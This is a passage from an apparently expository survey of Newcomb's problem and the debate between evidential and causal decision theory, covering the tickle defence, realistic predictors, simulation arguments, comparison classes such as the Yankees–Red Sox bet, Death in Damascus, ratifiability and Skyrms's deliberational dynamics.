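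The usual evidentialist answer is the tickle defence. Huttegger traces it to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In Eells's 1982 version, the lesion can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, for example by giving her a craving for cigarettes (the "tickle"). Susan knows her beliefs and desires, and once she takes them into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. P(K | A) then equals P(K), and EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke. By the same reasoning, an agent in Newcomb's problem that knows the beliefs and desires the forecast was based on should two-box.

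Gallow points out that Eells meant this as a defence of EDT, not as an argument that Newcomb problems never arise. José Luis Bermúdez does draw that conclusion. He counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he thinks they will agree in realistic cases because a player can gather all the readily available evidence about the forecast before acting.

The defence is vulnerable if the common cause affects how people reason rather than what they want. In Newcomb's problem, all the players want money and believe the same description of the game, so Neal infers that those who choose differently must use different decision rules or apply them differently. Eells held that a common cause could not affect which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal answers that everyone would then need to have already found the correct decision theory, and the long debate over Newcomb's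 problem suggests that many careful people have not.

Ahmed has a different reason for dismissing a lesion that works through decision rules. The lesion would presumably also cause smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation between smoking and cancer, even though EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal therefore imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that the correlation isn't causal. Smokers and abstainers then differ only in the rule they follow, and Susan can't infer from a craving beforehand which rule she will follow.

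Ahmed himself makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to betray each other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both deliberate in the same chancy way, neither can tell from their present desires and inclinations what they will decide. They find out only by deciding, and the decision is then new evidence about the other person. This is a serious difficulty for the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor would try to predict where an agent's reasoning will end, not just where it starts.

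*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a further difficulty, raised by Bas van Fraassen. Each prisoner might slip, either failing to betray the other when he means to or betraying him when he means not to. If the two prisoners' tendencies to slip are correlated, and do not depend on their beliefs, desires or deliberation, then no amount of knowledge about their beliefs, desires and deliberation will remove the correlation between their acts. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that even if deliberation did remove all the misleading evidence, it would not always lead to the right act. This objection applies only where no act is better in every state, so it does not affect Newcomb's problem.

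An agent might also doubt that the record applies to it because it considers its own choice unpredictable. Reuben Stern suggests that agents should consider themselves unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to them. Gallow accepts that an evidentialist who could two-box unpredictably should do so, but he notes that this does not settle the dispute between the theories, since CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not the choice is predictable.

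### How a real predictor could earn its record

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem "science-fictional". In his August 2026 analysis, Neal describes a predictor that needs only ordinary biographical facts, crude measurements, statistics and a willingness to lie. It would proceed as follows:

1. Sort people into categories by facts such as place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course.
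2. Use fake evidence to convince a sample of people that they face a predictor with a certain reliability, and record how many in each category one-box.
3. Check whether these rates would allow forecasts with the reliability that the sample was promised. If not, try again with new people and a lower figure.
4. Once the promised and achievable figures match, run the game in earnest.

Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that forecast two-boxing for everyone would be right 85% of the time but would give players no information about themselves. One that forecast the majority choice in each category would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally reliable for both groups, a predictor could always forecast one-boxing for the smaller category and do so at random 13.9% of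 the time for the larger one. It would then be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Its overall accuracy would be lower than that of the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, but one-boxers would be far more likely than two-boxers to find a full box.

A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives the idea some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers but only 17% of two-boxers had found the larger prize. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people. He also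 concedes that the search in step 3 might fail to find a usable reliability, though he thinks this unlikely.

Neal counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if the player's own probability that the predictor's forecast is right, given either act, stays at or close to the advertised reliability after she considers everything she knows. He calculated these probabilities for a reliability of 70% and various kinds of knowledge. The last column below gives the resulting difference in expected return.

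| What the player knows | Chance the forecast is right if she one-boxes | Chance the forecast is right if she two-boxes | V(one-box) − V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not which category she is in | 70% | 70% | $399,000 |
| Her category, one of two equally large ones, but not how either tends to choose | 70% | 70% | $399,000 |
| The same, but her category contains only 20% of people | 63.1% | 63.1% | $261,000 |
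| Her category, one of two equally large ones, and that she has a private trait that 20% of people share | 56.2% | 56.2% | $123,000 |
| Her category, which contains 20% of people; she expects both categories to favour two-boxing, the other more strongly | 76.9% | 28.7% | $55,000 |
| That the predictor always forecasts one-boxing for her category | 100% | 0% | −$1,000 |

The private trait could be having read Nozick's paper or having developed a headache while deliberating. A player might also think of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it. Neal thinks a predictor could limit such doubts by hiding its categories or making them narrow. But EDT's advice does not depend on the advertised 70% applying exactly to the player. In this table, the advice changes only in the last row, where she knows how the predictor treats people like her. Partial self-knowledge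 makes the record less informative about her, but one-boxing still has a much higher expected return.

### Why Neal would still take both boxes

Neal argues that players should two-box even when the record does apply to them. His main example is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills every box if most of the population would one-box and leaves every box empty otherwise. A player knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first considers these equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, one-boxing should make her 80% confident that most people one-box:

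(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone in the population has the same amount in the box, as in the example of the predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The only difference from that example is that the player no longer knows which choice the majority makes. An evidentialist could reply that if many populations played, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority, one-boxers would average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000.

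In the ordinary problem with categories, the causes connecting a player with the people in the predictor's sample might include upbringing, genes, religion or books they have all read. Neal argues that if the player knew exactly what the causes were, she would see that she should two-box, just as Susan should smoke. The same would be true whatever the causes were, so she should also two-box without knowing them. John Pollock similarly argued that if a predictor relies on a gene, a player who learned which variant she had would two-box in either case, so she doesn't need to find out.

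Ahmed rejects this step. The player's act is evidence about the box only until she learns about her gene, so he thinks she faces two different problems, before and after, which may have different answers. Anyone who assumes that this change in evidence makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is false. Neal's predictor is a good answer to the complaint that Newcomb's problem is pure fantasy, but a committed evidentialist can accept the whole mechanism and still one-box.

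### An agent that might be the simulation

Neal doubts that a predictor could be 99.99% reliable by sorting players into categories. A choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. Predicting such choices seems to require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts and surroundings. If minds depend only on how their parts function, as functionalists believe, the simulation would be conscious. A player deciding which boxes to take could then not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

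This uncertainty gives her a causal reason to one-box. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box. If she is the real person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the advantage of one-boxing for an agent that considers the two possibilities equally likely:

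0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

By CDT's standard, one-boxing is better even if the agent is almost certain that it isn't the simulation, as long as the probability that it is exceeds 1 in 1,001.

The argument assumes that a simulated player cares how much the real one receives. A player who cared only about money she could spend herself would ignore the possibility of being simulated, and EDT and CDT would disagree as before. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can never rule out being the real person. If the simulated player does care, both theories recommend one-boxing, so he concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT.

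Nobody knows whether such a simulation of a human is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and Neal suspects that even a good one would sometimes choose differently from the original. He notes that a predictor could easily copy an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, but he treats that as a separate problem. A predictor that uses only categories need not simulate anyone, so Neal's causal reason to one-box does not apply.

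Cooper and colleagues are less strict about what counts as a simulation. They suggest that an agent might identify with a forecast that is certain to match its act, even if the predictor ran no literal copy of the agent. They also allow for less reliable predictors. For example, a 75% reliable predictor might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent's probability of being the simulation should then be 1/4 or 1/3, but either probability is easily high enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

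Cooper and colleagues mainly ask whether this approach can always reconcile CDT with the policy that looks best before the game begins, given what the policy implies about how others will act. A policy assigns a probability to each act, so it may involve randomising. CDT permits a policy if an agent that is sure of following it sees nothing to gain by acting differently. They prove that if the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT permits the best policy under some beliefs about who the agent might be.

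CDT may permit much worse policies too. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora must decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion and usually copying the majority. CDT then permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 88% (for an expected payoff of roughly 2.19), about 36% (1.68) or zero (2.08). The first policy is the best available and the second is the worst. CDT permits her never to cooperate because a simulated Dorothea who expects the other two simulations to defect cannot change the majority.

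The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor follows the majority of three simulations. Neal finds that the best policy is to one-box with probability of about 99.98%, which is worth eight cents more than always one-boxing, and that CDT supports it. But if the agent is sure that all its counterparts will two-box, its choice cannot change the forecast. Under CDT it should then two-box, and the real player leaves with $1,000.

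The approach can also fail altogether if a slight change in the agent's policy makes the other parties' behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT does not permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs the agent could have about who it might be. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

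## Whose returns should the agent compare with its own?

Suppose that 1,000 people one-box, 1,000 people two-box, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group, so it fills the opaque box for 900 of the one-boxers and 100 of the two-boxers. We can compare the average payoffs of one-boxers and two-boxers across all the players, or only among players who found the same thing in the opaque box.

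| Players compared | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,000 (1,000 people) | $101,000 (1,000 people) | One-boxers, by $799,000 |
| Those with a full box | $1,000,000 (900 people) | $1,001,000 (100 people) | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Those with an empty box | $0 (100 people) | $1,000 (900 people) | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |

All three comparisons are correct. One-boxers have the higher pooled average because 90% of them had a full box, compared with 10% of two-boxers, and that difference is worth far more than the extra $1,000 that every two-boxer collects.

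### Simpson's paradox

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better than another in every part of a population but worse overall. Morton (2002) argues in *If You're so Smart Why Are You Ignorant?* that the same pattern underlies many of the cases where EDT and CDT disagree.

He gives the example of a journal that sends each paper to either its humanities or its social science referees. The referees label the paper with a discipline for their own records, and separately decide whether it is good enough to publish.

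| Referees | Accepted, all papers | Accepted, papers labelled "philosophy" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Social science | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Both | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 15 of 110 (about 14%) |

An author who learns only that her paper has the "philosophy" label should be slightly more pessimistic, because the label suggests that the paper went to the humanities referees, who reject more. But if she then learned which referees had it, the label would become good news, whichever they were. Morton thinks her pessimism is unreliable, because the paper would have had a worse chance with the same referees if they had not called it philosophy. He does not think it is simply irrational, since the statistics support it.

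In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) bases an objection to EDT on a similar change of mind. Mary faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in place of the million and $1 in place of the thousand. At 90% reliability, she expects $9 from one-boxing and $2 from two-boxing. She types her choice into a computer. Before anyone carries it out, she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she is not quite sure what she typed. She now values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1 if the opaque box is empty, or at $10 and $11 if it is full. Mary can therefore foresee that, whatever she sees, she will hope she typed "both".

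Arntzenius thinks that a rational person's preferences should not change in a way she could foresee merely because she learns more. He compares Mary's later self to a friend who shares her beliefs and desires, has seen what is in the boxes, and may tell her only what to do. The friend would tell her to take both boxes whatever they contain, and Arntzenius thinks Mary should follow that advice.

Mary's preference changes because she first values each option using P(K | A), but must use P(K) to calculate how she expects to value them after looking. If she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, she expects her later valuations to average $5 for one-boxing and $6 for two-boxing. An evidentialist can reply that Mary has not looked yet, and that people in her position who take the advice such a friend would give usually leave with $1.

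Separating people into smaller groups does not always make a comparison better. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment would hide its benefit. Morton therefore says that we need to know the causal set-up as well as the numbers. Causalists separate the players by the contents of the box because a player's choice has no effect on those contents. Evidentialists accept this causal claim, but deny that it makes the separated averages the ones that matter.

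### Three answers to "who faces the same choice?"

Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this isn't evidence for CDT. Comparing people's results shows how well they chose only if they faced the same choice, and Schwarz distinguishes three views of what counts as the same choice.

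Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose. Nobody facing Newcomb's problem can see into the opaque box, so all 2,000 players belong in the same class, and the one-boxers do far better. But Weatherson points out that a causalist thinks the opaque box is empty, while an evidentialist thinks it is full. If these beliefs counted as information, causalists and evidentialists would belong in different classes. Ahmed therefore has to limit the class to people who have not yet made up their minds, or ignore what the players believe about their own choices.

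Schwarz compares people for whom all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. In his view, players with a full box face a different choice from players with an empty one, so only the averages within each group matter. Two-boxers have the higher average return in both groups.

The broadest class contains everyone who faces the same general type of problem, whatever they see or find there. Schwarz associates it with functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. The theory assesses the rule behind a choice rather than the single act. Schwarz is unsure how its supporters decide which situations belong to one type. If "choosing from a menu" is a type, the dinner guests all faced the same problem. A supporter could answer that the host rewards people's past opinions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of what they will choose.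 But this answer already relies on a view about which differences between people matter.

### Two transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, Ahmed's class and the broadest class contain the same people. They differ if both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees what is in them before choosing. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the second box after seeing the million, and otherwise leaves the first box empty.

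Once the agent can see the money, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking everything. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents who would leave it usually see a million.

Suppose that 1,000 people would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the million, and another 1,000 would take both. The predictor again predicts 90% of each group correctly. Both groups take the $1,000 if the first box is empty.

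| Players compared | Would leave the $1,000 | Would take everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,100 (1,000 people) | $101,000 (1,000 people) |
| Those who see $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 (900 people) | $1,001,000 (100 people) |
| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 (100 people) | $1,000 (900 people) |

The broadest class includes all 2,000 people, and those who would leave the $1,000 are $799,100 ahead. Ahmed puts people who see a million and people who see an empty box in separate classes because they have different information. Schwarz also separates them, but because the contents are outside their control. Among people who see the million, those who take everything are $1,000 ahead, so Ahmed and Schwarz now agree.

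Like Gibbard and Harper, Arntzenius uses such a case against the argument from higher returns. He calls people who leave behind money they can see "insane", though everyone can foresee that they will end up richer. Supporters of functional decision theory disagree because they think an agent should act on the rule that brings it the best results when the predictor finds that it follows that rule.

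The case is awkward for anyone whose reason for one-boxing in the ordinary problem is that one-boxers are richer. The distribution of money is almost the same in the two problems, and the main difference is that the players can now see the money. Schwarz's class gives the same verdict whether the box is open or closed, and so does the broadest class. With Ahmed's class, a gap of about $799,000 is a reason to leave the $1,000 when the box is closed but not when it is open. Ahmed defends this with his rule that a return counts only if it is foreseeable on the agent's evidence. Schwarz thinks this rule already assumes EDT.

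### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius's other example is meant to show causalists ending up richer than evidentialists. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90%. Before each game, Mary must place one of two bets:

| Bet | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | Gains $1 | Loses $2 | Gains 70 cents |
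| On the Red Sox | Loses $1 | Gains $2 | Loses 70 cents |

So far both theories recommend betting on the Yankees. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of Mary's choices and the games' outcomes tells her whether she will win or lose.

If she hears that she will win, she is certain to gain $1 by betting on the Yankees or $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she is certain to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. Under EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. She hears before 90% of the games that she will lose, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game.

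A causalist treats the winner of the game as the state, because the bet does not affect it. Arntzenius assumes this bettor has no opinion about which bet he will place, so the bettor learns nothing about which team will win from hearing "you will win" or "you will lose". He still gives the Yankees a 90% chance, bets on them every time, and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

If 1,000 people back each team and the Yankees win for 90% of each group, the averages reverse as they do in Newcomb's problem.

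| Bettors compared | Yankees backers' average | Red Sox backers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +$0.70 (1,000 people) | −$0.70 (1,000 people) |
| Those told they would win | +$1 (900 people) | +$2 (100 people) |
| Those told they would lose | −$2 (100 people) | −$1 (900 people) |

Here the causalist relies on the pooled averages, and the evidentialist separates winners from losers. The causalist has a reason to pool, since whether a bet wins depends partly on which bet it is. Comparing winners only with winners is like testing a blood pressure drug by comparing only patients whose blood pressure ended up the same. For the bets, this method ignores the main advantage of backing the Yankees, which is that those bets usually win.

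### Two objections to the example

Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who agrees that the example fails, says the mistake is to mix two points of view. Before the announcement, Mary expects to do better by backing the Yankees, and EDT recommends that she do so. After the announcement, she expects to do better by backing the Red Sox, and EDT recommends that instead. Among people who have heard the same announcement, the Red Sox backers are always $1 better off. EDT seems to give bad advice only if we judge its recommendation from after the announcement by the averages from before it.

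This objection shows that Mary never makes a bet that looks worse than the alternative on her evidence, but she still loses 70 cents a game and foresees that she will. An evidentialist has to say that this predictable loss is not a sign of irrationality, because each bet was the best one available given what Mary knew. Two-boxers give a similar excuse for being poor when they say that two-boxing was the best act available given what was in the box.

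The other objection is that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed and Price draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone could coherently believe that their acts affect the past. Dummett saw a difficulty if the believer could also find out, before acting, whether the past event had happened, because they could then try to act in a way that broke the supposed connection.

Mary's case seems to have a similar problem. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet, and the Yankees are going to win. She is supposed to be free to back either team, and her bet doesn't affect the game. But if she backed the Yankees, she would win, and the perfect predictor would have been wrong.

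The difficulty remains even if the predictor is slightly imperfect. Suppose the announcement is correct 99% of the time, both for bets that win and for bets that lose. After hearing "you will win", a bettor should expect to gain about $1.75 by backing the Red Sox and $1.00 by backing the Yankees. After hearing "you will lose", the bettor should expect to lose about $1.00 on the Red Sox and $1.75 on the Yankees. EDT therefore still recommends the Red Sox every time, and its followers still lose 70 cents a game on average. This makes the objection about the wrong population the more important of the two.

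### A causalist who foresees her own bet

Another of Wells's objections concerns the causalist's average. Arntzenius's causalist has no opinion about which bet he will place. Wells replaces him with Casey, a reflective agent who foresees which rule she will follow.

Let y be the probability that the Yankees win. The causal values of the two bets are:

U(Yankees) = y × $1 − (1 − y) × $2 = 3y − 2

U(Red Sox) = (1 − y) × $2 − y × $1 = 2 − 3y

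CDT therefore recommends the Yankees only if y is greater than 2/3. Wells then shows that Casey cannot always follow this recommendation:

1. Suppose Casey hears that she will lose, and CDT recommends backing the Yankees. Then y is greater than 2/3.
2. Since her bet will lose, the Yankees will win exactly if she backs the Red Sox. Her probability that the Yankees win must therefore equal her probability that she backs the Red Sox.
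3. Her probability that she backs the Yankees is then less than 1/3.
4. But Casey knows that she follows CDT, so she should be confident that she will back the Yankees. This contradicts step 3.

If a reflective causalist hears that she will lose and becomes confident that she will back the Yankees, CDT recommends the Red Sox, and vice versa. She therefore cannot be confident of backing the Yankees while CDT recommends it. The problem does not arise when she hears that she will win, because if she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she is also confident that they will win. But someone who always backed the Yankees would hear that she was going to lose before one game in ten, so Casey cannot count on the steady average of 70 cents.

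Wells also considers a version in which the agent can pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. An evidentialist pays, because she expects to lose 70 cents a game if she hears the announcements and to gain 70 cents a game if she does not. Casey would keep her money if she could be sure of backing the Yankees anyway, but she cannot be sure, so she also pays. Both then back the Yankees in every game and end up equally rich.

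Arntzenius's example therefore does not show that reflective causalists do better than reflective evidentialists. It still shows that an unreflective causalist would do better than an evidentialist, so evidentialists cannot say that following EDT always makes people richer.

### Does every comparison class assume a theory?

Ahmed recognises that two-boxers do better over endless imagined repetitions with the contents of the opaque box held fixed. He objects that causalists have no "non-question-begging justification" for caring about those repetitions in particular. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed has no such justification for the repetitions he prefers, and that supporters of functional decision theory have none for theirs. Schwarz concludes that why-ain'cha-rich arguments always beg the question.

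The three classes give different combinations of verdicts in the three games:

| People who share | Newcomb's problem | Two transparent boxes | Yankees and Red Sox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | One-box, by $799,000 | Take everything, by $1,000 | Red Sox, by $1 |
| The same facts outside their control | Two-box, by $1,000 | Take everything, by $1,000 | Yankees, by $1.40 on average |
| The same general type of problem | One-box, by $799,000 | Leave the $1,000, by $799,100 | Yankees, by $1.40 |

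The $1.40 in the second row comes from holding fixed which team wins. Yankees backers are $2 ahead when the Yankees win, which is 90% of the time, and $4 behind when the Red Sox win. The announcement is also outside the bettor's control, but holding it fixed too would leave no one who bet the other way to compare with, because a perfect announcement and the game's result together determine which bet the person placed. Schwarz's class therefore depends on a judgement about which facts are relevant, and a causalist will leave out the announcement because it does not affect what either bet pays.

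The two formulas support Schwarz's charge. Averaging the returns of people who have the agent's evidence gives V, while comparing the acts within each state and then averaging across states, weighted by P(K), gives U. So choosing between these comparison classes amounts to choosing between EDT and CDT.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the taunts each side makes. When asked "Why aren't you rich?", a two-boxer can ask why the evidentialist isn't richer, since she left $1,000 on the table. The evidentialist compares the two-boxer with one-boxers in general, while the two-boxer compares the evidentialist with someone who had the same full box and took both boxes. Each taunt assumes the speaker's own standard of comparison, so it gives the other side no independent reason. They think that missing out in these ways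 makes a person's choice look absurd, but not irrational.

Huw Price, Ahmed's co-author, has tried to resolve the deadlock differently. His *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) describes a free bet on a fair coin. Betting on heads pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and betting on tails pays $50 if it lands tails. Based on the coin's chances alone, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. But the agent also learns, from a source with knowledge of the future, that the coin will land tails about 99% of the time when she bets and about half the time when she doesn't. If she compares her toss only with others on which she bets, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50.

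Lewis thought that reliable news of how a chance event will turn out should override the known chances in an agent's beliefs. If the agent has to bet on a coin toss, the news makes her 99% confident of tails, and CDT can recommend tails. If she is also allowed to decline, she learns only how the coin will land *if* she bets, and Price argues that CDT then has to use the 50% chance and recommend heads. It would be strange if being allowed to refuse a free bet changed which bet she should make.

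A causalist has a good answer, because the agent can foresee that she will not turn down free money. If q is her confidence that she will bet, her probability of tails is 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q). CDT recommends tails over heads whenever this exceeds 2/3, so q need only be above about 0.34. Lewis's version of CDT already excluded agents with foreknowledge of chance events.

Price proposes more broadly to tie causation to a deliberating agent's evidence, so that an outcome depends causally on an act if the act is the right kind of evidence for it. On one version of this view, the contents of the box in the standard Newcomb problem do depend causally on the agent's choice. They would then be within the agent's control, so even Schwarz's comparison class would include all the players. Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. A causalist who thinks that nothing the agent does now can affect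 the box will have no reason to adopt this new meaning of causation, so the disagreement about comparison classes becomes a disagreement about what causation is.

Schwarz's "always" is too strong in one respect. Arntzenius shows that if people's acts are uncorrelated with the states, and their beliefs match the frequencies, then maximising U also maximises average return. Someone who backs the Red Sox without any announcement loses money by every standard in the table, and that record is good evidence of bad choices. But EDT and CDT agree about such bets, so the record doesn't help decide between them.

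Arntzenius suggests that causalists should normally divide the possibilities into ones that are uncorrelated with their acts. This rules out dividing them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", but it would also rule out "the box is full" and "the box is empty". He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem because he has already argued, from Mary's foreseeable change of mind, that two-boxing is the right choice there. His reason for separating the players is therefore the argument about the friend's advice, and the separated averages give that argument no further support.

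## What happens when the choice is evidence about itself?

In Newcomb's problem, what an agent expects to do affects how much money it expects to find, but not which act CDT recommends. In some other problems, it also affects how CDT ranks the acts. As the agent leans towards an act, it gains evidence about the forecast, and that evidence makes the act look better or worse than before.

### Death in Damascus

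Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) adapts an old story into the standard example. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city listed in the book. He knows all this, and he knows that nothing he does now can change the book.

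Suppose that survival is worth $1,000 to him and death nothing, and that the book is 90% reliable for both cities. Let q be his confidence that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. He survives in Damascus if the book names Aleppo, and in Aleppo if it names Damascus, so

U(Damascus) = $1,000 × (0.1 + 0.8q)

U(Aleppo) = $1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8q)

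| Confidence that he will go to Aleppo | Probability that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $900 | $100 |
| 50% | 50% | $500 | $500 |
| 100% | 90% | $100 | $900 |

When the man is sure he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks $800 better, and when he is sure he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks $800 better. EDT, by contrast, values both cities at $100 regardless of q, because it uses P(K | A), which does not change with q. In an imagined long run, the man survives one time in ten in either city.

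*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, adds a $1 charge for the journey and makes Death a perfect predictor. EDT now recommends staying, since the man will die either way and staying saves him $1. The charge hardly matters for CDT. If the man is 90% confident that he will stay, staying has a causal value of $100 and fleeing $899. The two are equal when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay.

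### Choices that look better once made

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) discuss theories that imply Decision Dependence, their name for the claim that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. CDT is one such theory. Both of the man's options in Death in Damascus are self-frustrating, because each looks worse the more he expects to take it.

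A choice can also be self-reinforcing. Suppose the book belongs to a benefactor, who will wait in the predicted city and give the man $1,000 if they meet in Aleppo or $500 if they meet in Damascus. At 90% reliability, a man who is sure he will go to Aleppo values Aleppo at $900 and Damascus at $50. If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, he values Damascus at $450 and Aleppo at $100. Each choice looks right to someone who expects to make it, though going to Aleppo has twice the expected return of staying in Damascus.

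The break-even point is q = 7/24, or about 29%. Below that, CDT recommends staying in Damascus, and the recommendation gets stronger as the man grows more confident that he will stay. An agent that follows CDT may therefore end up with $450 or $900 a round, depending on what it first expected to do. EDT recommends Aleppo whatever the man expects to do.

### Ratifiability

An agent could try to escape the loop by asking how an act will look once it has settled on it. Let U(B | A) be the causal value of act B by the probabilities the agent would have if it were sure of performing A:

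U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(BK)

An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

U(A | A) equals V(A), the expected return on A. The test compares this return with what other acts would earn if the states occurred as often as they do for someone who performs A. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe first proposes this comparison as her account of how riches and rationality are connected.

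In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because it has the higher causal value whichever act the agent is sure of performing. With the benefactor, both cities are ratifiable, so ratifiability gives the agent no basis for choosing between $450 and $900. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable.

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His version conditions on the agent's final *decision* to perform A, so that the agent can ask what would happen if it decided on A but did B instead. Jeffrey wanted a decision theory without explicitly causal notions and hoped ratifiability would deal with Newcomb's problem, but he later came to doubt that it would. James Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), thinks that Jeffrey's doubts were not compelling, but that sound arguments from ratifiability presuppose CDT anyway.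 The reason seems to be that the formula evaluates B using the same state probabilities as for A, and an evidentialist would need some reason to do that.

William Harper proposed that an agent should choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal value, and that it may toss a coin if no ordinary act is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin to choose between the two cities is ratifiable if Death can foresee that the man will randomise but not how the coin will land. *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* objects that Harper's proposal requires mixed strategies to be freely available. Paul Weirich had already described a case in which they are not. If Death foresees that the man will randomise, Death abandons his appointment book and goes wherever the man is.

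### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms developed a model in which the agent keeps revising its opinion about what it will do as it evaluates its options. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both use versions of the model, which works as follows:

1. Give each act a starting probability.
2. Use these probabilities and the predictor's reliability to work out how likely each state is, and then the causal value of each act.
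3. Average the acts' causal values, weighted by the acts' probabilities. This average is the "status quo".
4. Raise the probability of acts that are better than the status quo.
5. Repeat until no act is better than the status quo. The agent is then in equilibrium.

Skyrms requires only that the rule for step 4 "seek the good", which means that it raises an act's probability only if the act beats the status quo, and raises the total probability of all acts that do.

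A simple rule of this kind multiplies each probability by 1,000, adds the number of dollars by which the act beats the status quo (or zero if it doesn't), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the man in Damascus starts out 10% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he proceeds like this:

| Revisions so far | Confidence in Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
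| 0 | 10.0% | $820 | $180 | $244 |
| 1 | 42.9% | $557 | $443 | $492 |
| 2 | 46.4% | $529 | $471 | $498 |
| 3 | 48.0% | $516 | $484 | $499 |
| In the limit | 50.0% | $500 | $500 | $500 |

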